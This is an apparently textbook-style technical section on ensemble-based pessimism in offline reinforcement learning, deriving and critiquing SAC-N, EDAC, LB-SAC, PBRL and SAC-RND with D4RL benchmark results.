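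## SAC-N and the minimum over all critics

An and colleagues' SAC-N is soft actor-critic with $N$ critics instead of two and no other changes. Its target takes the minimum over all $N$ critics. This rule beat the best earlier offline scores on D4RL, although in online training with ten critics it ruined learning on several tasks. Strong pessimism does less harm offline because the agent does not need to explore.

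### The critic and actor objectives

Critic $i$ minimizes its squared distance from a target over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D},\;a'\sim\pi}\left[\left(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a) - y\right)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma\left(\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_{\theta'_j}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\right).$$

The actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\;a\sim\pi}\left[\min_{j=1,\dots,N} Q_{\theta_j}(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a|s)\right].$$

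Neither objective needs a model of the behavior policy or out-of-distribution actions to penalize. All critics train on the same batch and toward the same target, so they differ only because their initial weights differ.

Unlike in REDQ, the minimum also governs the actor's choice between actions in the same state, so disagreement about an action lowers its value directly. Let $j^*$ be the critic with the lowest estimate at $(s,a)$. Except where two critics tie,

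$$\nabla_a \min_j Q_{\theta_j}(s,a) = \nabla_a Q_{\theta_{j^*}}(s,a).$$

At each action, only the one of the $N$ critics with the lowest value contributes to the actor's step. With 500 critics and a batch of 256 states, at least 244 critics therefore have no effect on a given actor update.

Suppose two critics both estimate the value of the dataset's action at 10. To the right, one critic's estimate rises by 2 per unit and the other's falls by 1. The mean rises by 0.5 per unit, so an actor that follows the mean moves right. The minimum falls by 1 per unit to the right and by 2 per unit to the left, so SAC-N's actor stays at the dataset's action. One critic whose estimate falls to the right is enough to keep the actor from moving that way. If every critic's estimate rises to the right, the minimum rises too, and the actor moves right.

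### Reading the minimum as a lower confidence bound

Treat the critics' estimates at one state and action as $N$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each estimate is then $Q_j = m + \sigma z_j$, where $z_j$ is a standard normal draw. The lowest estimate belongs to the lowest draw:

$$\min_j Q_j = m + \sigma \min_j z_j.$$

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the expected lowest of $N$ draws is the expected highest with its sign reversed. Let $c(N)$ stand for the expected highest, and $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Then

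$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_j Q_j\right] = m - c(N)\,\sigma, \qquad c(N) = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\Phi'(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz.$$

This is a lower confidence bound whose coefficient depends only on the number of critics. The integral has no simple closed form for large $N$, so An and colleagues use an approximation that Royston published in 1982:

$$c(N) \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{N-\pi/8}{N-\pi/4+1}\right).$$

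For ten critics the fraction is $9.607/10.215 = 0.9405$, and a standard normal variable falls below 1.56 with that probability.

| Critics $N$ | Fraction | $c(N)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7258 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.9405 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 0.9879 | 2.25 |
| 500 | 0.9988 | 3.03 |

The approximation runs slightly high for small ensembles. For two critics the exact value is 0.56.

Going from 10 to 50 critics adds 0.70 standard deviations of pessimism, and going from 50 to 500 adds only 0.78. Rearranging Royston's formula shows why:

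$$N \approx \frac{0.61}{1-\Phi(c)} - 0.21.$$

The denominator is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than $c$ standard deviations below its mean. It shrinks roughly like $e^{-c^2/2}$, and the ensemble must grow in inverse proportion to make it likely that one of the critics falls that far below the mean. A penalty of one standard deviation requires about 4 critics, two require about 27, three about 450, and four about 19,000.

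Small differences in $c(N)$ still matter because the penalty enters every target. If the spread $\sigma$ were 0.1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalties would add up to $\gamma\,c(N)\,\sigma/(1-\gamma)$, or about 15 with ten critics and 30 with 500.

### What the normal distribution hides

With 500 critics, the size of the penalty depends on the lowest 0.1 percent of the distribution of estimates, where the normal assumption is hardest to check. If the estimates followed a uniform distribution with the same standard deviation, no estimate could be more than $1.73\,\sigma$ below the mean. Going from 10 to 500 critics would then raise the penalty only from $1.42\,\sigma$ to $1.73\,\sigma$. A Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, would give a penalty of about $4.3\,\sigma$ with 500 critics.

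Assuming that the critics' errors are independent is no safer here than it was for REDQ. If any two critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the minimum over 500 critics lies only $0.96\,\sigma$ below the mean, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single critic's error. The minimum over four independent critics would lie further below the mean than that.

### The penalty on random and behavior actions

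An and colleagues tested the confidence-bound interpretation on halfcheetah-medium. With ten critics, the estimates were more spread out for random actions than for the behavior policy's actions. The penalty, measured as the ensemble's mean minus its minimum, was also larger for random actions, and it closely followed the standard deviation of the estimates, as expected from the formula. The gap between the penalties for random actions and the behavior policy's actions widened as $N$ increased.

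The widening follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If the spread is $\sigma_r$ on random actions and $\sigma_b$ on behavior actions, the gap is $c(N)(\sigma_r - \sigma_b)$, which grows with $N$ whenever $\sigma_r > \sigma_b$. The widening confirms that adding critics strengthens the penalty on unfamiliar actions, but it can't show the critics' errors because it involves no measured return.

### Scores on D4RL

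The main test covered 18 Gym-MuJoCo datasets, six for each of three robots, with 3 million training steps and four runs per dataset. Besides the four kinds of data described earlier, it included expert data and "full-replay" data, the latter being everything an agent stored while it trained to expert level. The table gives results for six of the datasets and the average over all 18.

| Dataset | Behavior cloning | SAC (2 critics) | CQL | SAC-N | $N$ in SAC-N |
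|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 43.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 10 |
| halfcheetah-full-replay | 62.9 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 10 |
| hopper-medium | 54.1 | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 500 |
| hopper-expert | 107.7 | 0.7 | 106.5 | 110.3 | 500 |
| walker2d-medium | 70.9 | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 20 |
| walker2d-expert | 108.7 | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 | 100 |
| Average of all 18 | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | |

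SAC-N gained most on data from mediocre policies. Behavior cloning did about as well as SAC-N on expert data. SAC with two critics usually collapsed, but it slightly beat SAC-N on halfcheetah-full-replay, whose transitions come from every stage of an agent's training.

An ensemble without the minimum gave no protection. An and colleagues also tested random ensemble mixture, the randomly weighted average from the REDQ experiments, with 2 to 1,000 critics, and the best result averaged 6.2. Adding critics to CQL made it worse. Its score on hopper-medium fell from 61.9 with two critics to 43.7 with 100, probably because the extra critics made an already pessimistic method more so.

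The large ensemble trained faster than its size suggests, because a graphics card evaluates the critics in parallel. On hopper-medium, 1,000 updates took 44.1 seconds with 500 critics, 21.4 seconds with two, and 38.2 seconds for CQL. Over 3 million updates, that is about 37 hours for SAC-N and 18 for ordinary SAC. Memory use rose from 1.3 gigabytes with two critics to 5.1 with 500.

### Why Hopper took 500 critics

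On hopper-medium, SAC-N scored 7.3 with 50 critics and 100.3 with 500. By the formula, the larger ensemble adds 0.78 standard deviations of pessimism, which on this dataset was enough to turn failure into expert-level performance. On hopper-expert, the score rose from 2.3 to 110.3. But on hopper-medium-replay, 50 critics already scored 100.9, and An and colleagues report that five or fewer were enough on the replay datasets in general. Those datasets contain the actions of an agent that kept changing as it learned, so they cover more of the action space.

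SAC-N's need for hundreds of critics suggests that they contribute more than a larger coefficient $c(N)$. If the penalty $c(N)\,\sigma$ were all that mattered, the algorithm could estimate $\sigma$ from ten critics and subtract 3.03 times that estimate from their mean, with no need for 500 networks. An and colleagues trace the need for so many critics to gradients with respect to the action that point in similar directions across critics, the observation behind their next method, EDAC.

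The Hopper result has also been hard to match in later comparisons. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses SAC-N as a baseline for a lighter method and takes the SAC-N scores from published reports. The score it lists for hopper-medium is 40.8, less than half the original figure. SAC-N's average over nine datasets is 83.5 in *UNIQ*, compared with 92.7 for the same nine in the original results, and hopper-medium accounts for most of the difference.

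### The failure on pen-human

SAC-N did badly on one task, Adroit's pen-human, where other methods worked. The dataset has only about 5,000 transitions, all from human demonstrations. With 100 critics, SAC-N scored 9.5, while behavior cloning scored 25.8 and CQL scored 35.2 in the same experiments. CQL's original paper reported 55.8. On pen-cloned, which mixes the demonstrations with data from a policy that imitates them, SAC-N scored 64.1 and beat both behavior cloning and CQL.

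An and colleagues suggest that the small dataset is part of the reason. With so few transitions, the critics may disagree almost everywhere, even near the demonstrations, and then the penalty cannot single out the actions to avoid. But the dataset's size cannot be the whole explanation, because EDAC scored 52.1 on the same demonstrations with only 20 critics. We can learn little about either method from the other Adroit tasks, because most scores there were close to zero.

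### Is it more than imitation?

A pessimistic critic could lead to good scores just by keeping the policy close to the data. To test whether SAC-N works this way, An and colleagues drew 500,000 state-action pairs from each medium dataset and measured how far the trained policy's action was from the recorded one in the same state. SAC-N's actions covered a wider range of distances than CQL's. The researchers take this as support for penalizing actions according to the critics' confidence.

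On hopper-medium, behavior cloning scored 54.1 and SAC-N scored 100.3, so SAC-N's policy must have found better behavior than the average in the dataset.

Neither result establishes that the critics were accurate at the actions the policy chose. Distance from the data describes the policy, and ordinary SAC with two critics also moves far from the data, with disastrous results. The high return shows that SAC-N's unfamiliar actions were good, but a critic can rank actions well while its values are far too low. Determining whether the critics were accurate would require comparing their spread with measured error, as described earlier.

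### Large batches instead of more critics

*Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2022) found that much smaller ensembles can produce a similar penalty. LB-SAC (large-batch SAC) keeps SAC-N's objectives but uses 10,000 transitions per update instead of 256. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the batch-size ratio, $\sqrt{10{,}000/256} = 6.25$. It needed between 2 and 8 critics on HalfCheetah and at most 50 on Hopper.

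LB-SAC averaged 86.4 on the same 18 datasets, against 84.5 for SAC-N. About 40 percent of that difference comes from a single dataset, walker2d-full-replay, so it is safer to say the two methods perform equally well. LB-SAC was more clearly faster, training in a third to a quarter of the time on average. On hopper-medium it needed 115 minutes, while SAC-N needed 508. It saved no memory, because its large batches used up the memory freed by having fewer critics.

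To find out why this works, Nikulin and colleagues tracked the spread on random actions divided by the spread on dataset actions. The ratio grew faster with larger batches. SAC-N eventually reached the same ratio with the ordinary batch and the same number of critics when they trained it for 10 million steps instead of 1 million, so larger batches had only sped up the ratio's growth. The spread levelled off on dataset actions but kept growing for a very long time on random actions.

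The dataset is the same after 10 million steps as after 1 million, so the evidence about any action has not changed, yet the critics disagree more about unfamiliar actions. This is a problem for the view that the spread measures epistemic uncertainty. The penalty is $c(N)\,\sigma$, and $\sigma$ depends on the length of training, the batch size and the learning rate as well as on the data. The ratio may still rank actions sensibly, but its size at any moment depends partly on the training schedule.

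The experiments also suggest that staying close to the data matters more than the comparison with CQL implies. On halfcheetah-medium with the ordinary batch size, the score began to rise only after the mean squared distance between the policy's actions and the dataset's had fallen to about 0.3. Larger batches brought the policy to that point sooner.

The benefit of larger batches shrank as batch size approached 40,000, and raising the learning rate without enlarging the batch made training stagnate. On hopper-medium, 50 critics with large batches still fell short. Nikulin and colleagues reached a score of 100.7 there with 25 critics by adding layer normalization, which further increased the penalty on unfamiliar actions. On halfcheetah-medium, layer normalization made the policy too conservative and lowered its score by almost ten points.

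### From a minimum to a set of plausible values

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat SAC-N as one case of a more general method. They work with a finite list of actions, so each critic supplies a vector of values for a state, one per action. From these vectors they build a set $\mathcal{U}(s)$ of plausible ones, and they value a policy by the worst vector in the set:

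$$\min_{q\in\mathcal{U}(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,q(a).$$

SAC-N provably corresponds to a box of action-value vectors, where each action's value can lie anywhere between its lowest and highest estimate. The worst vector in the box takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, whatever the policy, and may match no critic in the ensemble.

Suppose one critic estimates the values of actions A and B as 10 and 4, and another estimates them as 4 and 10. Under either critic, choosing between A and B at random has an expected value of 7. SAC-N gives 4 because it takes the minimum for each action before averaging, using the second critic's estimate for A and the first's for B.

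The convex hull of the critics' vectors avoids this. It contains only weighted averages of whole vectors, so the worst case is always a single critic's valuation of the entire policy, which is 7 in the example. An ellipsoid fitted to the vectors gives a lower confidence bound,

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\bar{Q}(s,a) - k\sqrt{\pi^\top C\,\pi},$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the estimates across actions, $\pi$ in the second term is the vector of action probabilities, and $k$ sets the share of critics that the ellipsoid covers. Here too the example gives 7, since the critics' errors on A and B cancel. A policy that mixes actions therefore looks better under these sets than under a box. This may be why Chenreddy and Delage observed that SAC-N's policies became deterministic sooner.

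The tests of the sets used data from three behavior policies that took different amounts of risk. The table gives average scores, scaled so that the reference policy scores 100.

| Task and amount of data | SAC-N (box) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid covering 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 74 | 79 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 |
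| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 |

The differences are largest when data are scarce. In the two small tabular problems, an ellipsoid covering 90 percent of the critics generally did better than one covering all of them. Chenreddy and Delage think the 90 percent ellipsoid filters out outlying critics. SAC-N, by contrast, always uses the lowest critic's estimate, even if that critic is an outlier.

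Changing the shape of the set does not guarantee that the critics will disagree in the right places. Chenreddy and Delage point out that the training loss has a degenerate solution in which all the value vectors coincide, because they all regress toward the same target. Something else, such as early stopping or a fixed random component in the network, has to keep the vectors different.

All of these tasks have few actions, and the advantage should shrink in continuous control. As a policy concentrates on a single action, the convex hull's worst case becomes the lowest critic estimate for that action, as in SAC-N, and the ellipsoid's becomes the mean estimate minus $k$ standard deviations.

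## EDAC and the diversity of action gradients

On hopper-medium, SAC-N failed with 50 critics but reached expert-level performance with 500. To find out why, An and colleagues computed each critic's gradient with respect to the action and, for each ensemble size, recorded the cosine similarity of the least similar pair. The policy did worse when even those two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction.

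This correlation is weak evidence of a cause. Fifty critics form 1,225 pairs and 500 form 124,750, so the lowest similarity tends to fall as the ensemble grows, even if a typical pair is no less aligned. EDAC (ensemble-diversified actor-critic) is a better test because it pushes the gradients apart without changing the number of critics. With 50 critics on hopper-medium, a mild push raised the score from 7.3 to 102.2.

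### The direction that escapes the penalty

Take a state $s$ and an action $a$ from the dataset, and assume that training has brought all $N$ critics to the same value there, $Q(s,a)$. Let $g_j = \nabla_a Q_j(s,a)$ be the gradient of critic $j$. If the policy moves a small distance $k$ in the direction of a unit vector $w$, then to first order

$$Q_j(s,a+kw) \approx Q(s,a) + k\,w^\top g_j.$$

The first term is the same for every critic, so the variance comes entirely from the second:

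$$\text{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw)\big) \approx k^2\, w^\top \text{Var}(g)\, w.$$

Here $\text{Var}(g)$ is the $d\times d$ covariance matrix of the gradients across the ensemble, where $d$ is the number of components in an action. Disagreement therefore depends on direction. It is lowest along the eigenvector $w_{\min}$ with the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$, where the variance is $k^2\lambda_{\min}$.

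To bound that eigenvalue, An and colleagues assume that every gradient has length 1. Their Lemma 1 then gives the total variance, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. It equals the average squared length of the gradients minus the squared length of their mean $\bar g$:

$$\text{tr}\,\text{Var}(g) = \frac1N\sum_j \|g_j\|^2 - \|\bar g\|^2 = 1 - \|\bar g\|^2.$$

Now let the least similar pair have cosine similarity $1-\epsilon$. All the other pairs are at least as similar, so

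$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big(N + \sum_{i\neq j} g_i^\top g_j\Big) \ge 1 - \frac{N-1}{N}\,\epsilon.$$

The total variance is therefore at most $\frac{N-1}{N}\epsilon$. Eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are never negative, and the smallest of $d$ of them cannot exceed their average. This gives Proposition 1:

$$\text{Var}\big(Q_j(s,a+kw_{\min})\big) \le \frac{1}{d}\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,k^2\epsilon.$$

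Hopper's actions have three components. With 50 critics and $\epsilon = 0.1$, there is a direction in which moving the action a distance $k$ gives the critics' values a standard deviation of at most $0.18k$, although each critic's steepest slope is 1.

The actor often moves in the direction where the critics disagree least. Suppose two critics have unit gradients that lie 10 degrees to either side of a common direction. For a sideways step, their slopes are +0.17 and −0.17, so they disagree. Along the common direction, both slopes are 0.98, so the minimum over critics rises as fast as each estimate. If that shared slope is an error, SAC-N's penalty does nothing to stop the actor from following it.

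A small $\epsilon$ implies that some direction has little penalty, but a large $\epsilon$ does not imply that every direction has enough, because a single unusual critic can make $\epsilon$ large while the other critics' gradients all point the same way.

### Total variance instead of the smallest eigenvalue

The derivation suggests training the critics to maximize $\lambda_{\min}$. Standard methods for finding the smallest eigenvalue are iterative, and An and colleagues judged backpropagation through the iterations too inefficient, so EDAC maximizes the sum of the eigenvalues instead. By Lemma 1, this is equivalent to minimizing the length of the mean gradient, and therefore the average cosine similarity between pairs of gradients.

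Write $u_j = g_j/\|g_j\|$ for the direction of critic $j$'s gradient. For each transition in a batch, EDAC adds the following term to the critics' loss:

$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j} u_i^\top u_j.$$

The weight $\eta$ sets its strength. The sum has $N(N-1)$ terms, but the computation does not have to go through the pairs, because

$$\sum_{i\neq j} u_i^\top u_j = \Big\|\sum_j u_j\Big\|^2 - N.$$

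Adding up the $N$ direction vectors once is enough, so the cost grows linearly with the size of the ensemble. EDAC keeps SAC-N's target $y$ and its actor update. Only the critics' loss changes, to

$$\sum_{i}\big(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)-y\big)^2 + \frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}u_i^\top u_j,$$

averaged over the batch. With $\eta=0$, this is SAC-N.

Maximizing the total variance does not guarantee that the gradients spread evenly in all directions. An and colleagues argue that it does, and that every eigenvalue then approaches $1/d$, the highest value the smallest one can reach. An even spread minimizes the loss, but so do other arrangements. If half the critics' gradients point left and half point right in a two-dimensional action space, the mean is zero and the total variance is 1, its maximum. But the critics do not disagree about moving up or down, so $\lambda_{\min}=0$. Random initial weights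 make such a split unlikely.

Small ensembles face a stricter limit because the covariance matrix of $N$ gradients has rank at most $N-1$. In Adroit's pen task, actions have 24 components and EDAC used 20 critics, so to first order the critics agree completely in at least five independent directions. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore fixed at zero, and raising it cannot explain EDAC's success on pen-human.

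### Disagreement by construction

The following argument is an inference from EDAC's loss, not a result that An and colleagues report. Take a one-dimensional action and two critics that both estimate the value of the dataset's action at 10. The diversity term is lowest when their slopes have opposite signs, say +1 and −1. At a distance $k$ from the dataset's action, their estimates are $10+k$ and $10-k$, so

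$$\min(10+k,\;10-k) = 10 - |k|.$$

The minimum of the two estimates falls on both sides of the dataset's action, so an actor that maximizes it stays there, whatever the true slope. At displacement $k$, the critics' mean is wrong by $3|k|$ if the true value rises by 3 per unit to the right, and correct if the true value is flat. The standard deviation of the two estimates is $|k|$ in both cases, so it does not indicate the size of the error.

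The same thing happens with more critics and more action components. Suppose the directions $u_j$ average to zero, which minimizes the diversity term. For any step $w$, the numbers $w^\top u_j$ then also average to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is negative. That critic's estimate falls along $w$, and so does the minimum over the critics. If the gradients span the action space, this is true of every nonzero $w$, so the dataset's action is a local maximum of that minimum. The sizes of the gradients affect how fast the minimum falls but not where it peaks.

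Fully minimizing the diversity term would therefore make the critics disagree whether or not the data justified it, and would keep the policy at the dataset's actions. But on the medium datasets, EDAC's policies chose actions farther from the data than CQL's did, and they scored far above behavior cloning on most of those datasets, so the term cannot have been fully minimized.

The Bellman error, the squared distance between each critic and its target, counteracts the diversity term. Suppose the data contain two more actions in nearly the same state, 0.1 to either side of the first, with targets 5 higher on the right and 5 lower on the left. A flat critic misses each of these two targets by 5, which adds 50 to the squared error. With two critics, the diversity term can fall by at most $4\eta$ per transition, or $12\eta$ over the three. At $\eta=1$, this reduction of at most 12 is smaller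 than the added error of 50, so both critics keep the correct slope. If the two neighboring actions were missing from the dataset, one critic could reverse its slope without increasing the Bellman error.

The strongest argument for EDAC as a measure of uncertainty is that the diversity term has the most influence where the data leave the slope undetermined, which is where critics ought to disagree. This also makes the result depend on $\eta$ and on the scale of the rewards, since squared errors grow with that scale and cosines do not.

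An and colleagues varied $\eta$ on Hopper with the ensemble fixed at 50 critics. They note that a larger $\eta$ can make the policy more conservative, which hurts when the data come from a poor policy. Behavior cloning's scores help to show how far this goes:

| Hopper dataset | Behavior cloning | $\eta=0$ | $\eta=0.5$ | $\eta=1$ | $\eta=2$ | $\eta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 3.7 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
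| medium | 54.1 | 7.3 | 102.2 | 101.6 | 94.5 | 75.5 |
| medium-replay | 16.6 | 100.9 | 100.3 | 101.0 | 100.2 | 20.6 |
| full-replay | 19.9 | 105.6 | 104.9 | 105.4 | 104.0 | 106.3 |
| medium-expert | 53.9 | 46.9 | 103.8 | 110.7 | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| expert | 107.7 | 2.3 | 110.3 | 110.1 | 109.8 | 109.9 |

On the first three datasets, the strongest setting moves the score towards that of behavior cloning, as the anchoring argument predicts. On full-replay and medium-expert, the score stays far above that of cloning. Both datasets contain expert-level behavior, so a policy could stay close to the good actions in the data and still beat a clone that imitates good and bad actions alike. This explanation is a guess, because the sweep doesn't measure how far the policy's actions are from those in the data.

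### Similar scores with fewer critics

EDAC averaged 85.2 on the 18 Gym-MuJoCo datasets, and SAC-N averaged 84.5. The table shows each robot's average over its six datasets and the number of critics used in those runs.

| Robot | SAC-N | Critics in SAC-N | EDAC | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 76.0 | 10 | 75.6 | 10 |
| Hopper | 92.8 | 200 to 500 | 92.4 | 50 |
| Walker2d | 84.5 | 20 (100 on expert data) | 87.6 | 10 |

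All of the gain in the average comes from Walker2d, but the Hopper result is more important. An and colleagues report that fewer than 50 critics were enough there, though the runs in the table used 50. On hopper-medium, EDAC took 30.8 seconds per 1,000 updates and used 1.8 gigabytes of memory, about 70 percent of SAC-N's time and 35 percent of its memory. Most runs set the weight $\eta$ to 1. On halfcheetah-random and hopper-random, the best weight was zero, so EDAC's scores there are those of SAC-N with a small ensemble.

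EDAC's results have also held up better than SAC-N's in later comparisons. Upadhyay lists published scores for nine of these datasets, and EDAC averages 92.9 on them, close to the 93.5 in the original results.

On Adroit's pen-human, where SAC-N had failed, EDAC scored 52.1 with $\eta=1000$, a thousand times the usual Gym setting. The experiment also normalized rewards, which strengthens the effect of a given $\eta$. Such a strong diversity term would probably keep the policy close to the human demonstrations, which may be what the task needs. On pen-cloned, EDAC scored 68.2 with $\eta=10$. An and colleagues preferred this lower value because it reduced the loss of performance late in training.

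The diversity term did little for CQL, which doesn't depend on disagreement among critics. Adding it raised the hopper-medium score from 61.9 to 69.2 at best.

### Raising the variance directly

A simpler way to make critics disagree is to reward variance in their estimates for the dataset's actions. An and colleagues tried this on walker2d-expert with the same number of critics as EDAC.

| Method | Return | Average estimate | Spread on behavior actions | Spread on random actions |
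|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance bonus, weight 100 | 20 | −95 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Variance bonus, weight 200 | 368 | −929 | 10.6 | 15.1 |
| EDAC | 5,236 | 392 | 1.2 | 10.5 |

With a weight of 50, the estimates grew until they overflowed. The variance bonus makes critics disagree about actions in the data almost as much as about random ones, so the penalty lowers every value. EDAC keeps the critics' values close together at the dataset's actions and separates only their slopes with respect to the action, so their spread is almost nine times as large on random actions as on the dataset's.

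A rough calculation suggests that EDAC's critics were only moderately pessimistic here, underestimating the return by about a quarter on average. A return of 5,236 earned evenly over 1,000 steps is about 5.2 per step, which gives a discounted return of about 520 with $\gamma=0.99$. The critics' average estimate was 392.

### Training on sampled actions

EDAC changes the critics' slopes at actions in the data. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train on actions outside it. Their method, PBRL, takes states from the dataset and samples actions from the current policy. Nobody has recorded what happens after those actions, so PBRL gives each critic an artificial target made from its own estimate:

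$$Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\,\sigma(s,a), \qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot|s).$$

PBRL subtracts the same amount from every critic, so it uses the existing disagreement, whereas EDAC adds more. PBRL's target also drops further each time a critic reaches it, for as long as the critics disagree. The decline stops when the critics agree, when nearby data pull the estimates back up, or when the estimate reaches zero, because the implementation doesn't let the target go below that. Bai and colleagues start with a large $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ and reduce it during training.

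PBRL also subtracts $\beta_{\text{in}}\,\sigma$ from the ordinary targets, but the best values of $\beta_{\text{in}}$ were between 0.0001 and 0.01, so this penalty is tiny. Nearly all the pessimism must come from the sampled actions and from the actor, which maximizes the minimum over critics. Bai and colleagues also tried weight penalties, spectral normalization and pessimistic initial values in place of the sampled actions, but none worked adequately. Giving every sampled action a target of zero made the critics too pessimistic.

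PBRL comes with a theorem about what a good penalty has to do. With high probability, it must be at least as large as the error that limited data cause in the target, at every state and action. In a linear Markov decision process, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features $\phi(s,a)$, a penalty of the form

$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$$

has this property for a suitable $\beta$. The matrix $\Lambda$ sums $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data, plus a small multiple of the identity. With finite lists of states and actions, the square root reduces to $1/\sqrt{n+\lambda}$, where $n$ counts how often the pair occurs in the data and $\lambda$ is that small multiple. Bai and colleagues show that it also equals the standard deviation of the value in a Bayesian linear regression, which the spread of an ensemble is meant to approximate.

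Their theorem extends the guarantee to training with sampled actions, but only if the target for each sampled action is that action's true expected reward plus next value. They acknowledge that this target is impossible to obtain in practice. The theorem doesn't cover PBRL's artificial target, and it assumes fixed features, which neural critics don't have. The theory explains why disagreement could bound the error but doesn't show that PBRL's disagreement does.

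In the Walker2d experiments, the critics disagreed least on the dataset's actions, slightly more after a little added noise, and much more on heavily perturbed or random actions, which is the desired ordering. The policy's actions had values close to those of the dataset's actions. Like An and colleagues' experiment on random actions, these experiments compare the spread of the critics' estimates between types of action, but do not compare it with measured errors.

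PBRL averaged 74.4 on 15 Gym-MuJoCo datasets after 1 million training steps, compared with 67.4 for CQL. EDAC averaged 82.9 on the same datasets, but after 3 million steps. PBRL-Prior, a variant of PBRL that adds a fixed network with random weights to each critic, averaged 76.7. Near the data, the trainable part of each critic learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere the random values remain, so the critics disagree without having their action gradients pushed in opposite directions.

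### A novelty penalty without an ensemble

If a penalty's main job is to keep the policy near the data, it shouldn't need a critic ensemble. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, built a method that tests this idea. SAC-RND has two critics and a separate novelty detector, which consists of a frozen network $\bar f$ with random weights and a second network $f$ that learns to reproduce its output on the dataset. The prediction error

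$$b(s,a) = \|f(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\|^2$$

is small for familiar pairs and larger for unfamiliar ones. Training of the detector finishes before the policy starts to learn. SAC-RND then subtracts $\beta\,b(s,a)$ from the value in both the critics' target and the actor's objective.

Nikulin and colleagues found that, on walker2d-medium, such a detector separated dataset actions from noisy and random ones about as well as 25 trained SAC-N critics, although earlier work had concluded that it could not distinguish familiar from unfamiliar actions well enough. When the random network took the concatenated state and action as input, the actor could not follow the penalty's gradient to low-penalty actions. Using the state to scale and shift the network's hidden features for the action made the penalty smoother, and the actor could then follow its gradient.

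To check this, they removed the critics and trained the actor on the penalty and the entropy bonus alone. With the improved network, the actor learned to copy the behavior policy. The penalty contains no information about rewards or values, so it penalizes unfamiliar actions even when their values are easy to predict. An and colleagues' main argument for ensembles was that such actions should be allowed.

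SAC-RND nevertheless averaged 85.2 on the 18 Gym-MuJoCo datasets, the same as EDAC. It ran a million updates in 19.6 minutes, about as long as SAC-N took with ten critics. With 500 critics, SAC-N took 424 minutes in the same setup. Scores at this level therefore don't require estimating uncertainty about value with a critic ensemble. However, SAC-RND differs from EDAC in other ways, including layer normalization in its critics and batches of 1,024 on these tasks instead of the usual 256. Nikulin and colleagues also chose $\beta$ separately for each dataset from 11 candidates, with selected values ranging from 0.1 to 25.

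The novelty detector's performance also depends on design choices. The average score over six datasets ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending only on how the learned network $f$ combined state and action. On hopper-random, SAC-RND scored 31.3 in the original paper, but *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) lists 19.6 from a later evaluation, with large differences between runs. The 2024 paper's own method, SAC-DRND, which also has two critics and no ensemble, scored 32.7 with little variation.

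The methods differ more clearly on AntMaze, where SAC-RND averaged 76.6 and MSG, an ensemble whose critics each have their own target, averaged 83.6. Nikulin and colleagues could not get a score above zero there with either SAC-N or EDAC. Diversifying the critics' action gradients was evidently not enough for long tasks with rare rewards.

### Better calibration or a better score

Other methods also use EDAC's diversity term, including RAVL, which trains on rollouts from a dynamics model. Chenreddy and Delage adapted the term to finite action sets, where the gradient with respect to the action does not exist. They replace the gradient with a vector of the differences between each action's value and the value of the dataset's action, and penalize the cosine similarity of these vectors across critics. They write that experiments have shown that diversity improves uncertainty estimation.

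An and colleagues found that EDAC's spread was much larger on random actions than on behavior actions. This does not establish that the spread carries information about error, because the one-dimensional example shows how the same difference could arise even if it carried none.

Rescaling the spread does not solve this problem. Upadhyay's UNIQ divides the spread of an ensemble's state values by a high quantile of the Bellman errors on held-out transitions. This makes spreads comparable between tasks, but Upadhyay describes it as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for individual states. Dividing every spread by the same number does not change how the states rank, so a state with a misleadingly small spread still looks safer than one with a larger spread.

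A direct test would be to train EDAC at several values of $\eta$ with the same number of critics and compare the spread with the measured error at each value. If the diversity term improves calibration, the spread should predict the error better as $\eta$ increases from zero. If the term only anchors the policy, returns could rise without that improvement.

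## Shared and independent training targets

REDQ, SAC-N and EDAC train every critic towards the same target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that a shared pessimistic target can raise some estimates that it should lower. The paper's algorithm, MSG (Model Standard-deviation Gradients), gives each critic its own target and applies pessimism only in the actor's update. MSG did far better than shared targets on AntMaze, though perhaps not for the reason the paper's theory suggests.

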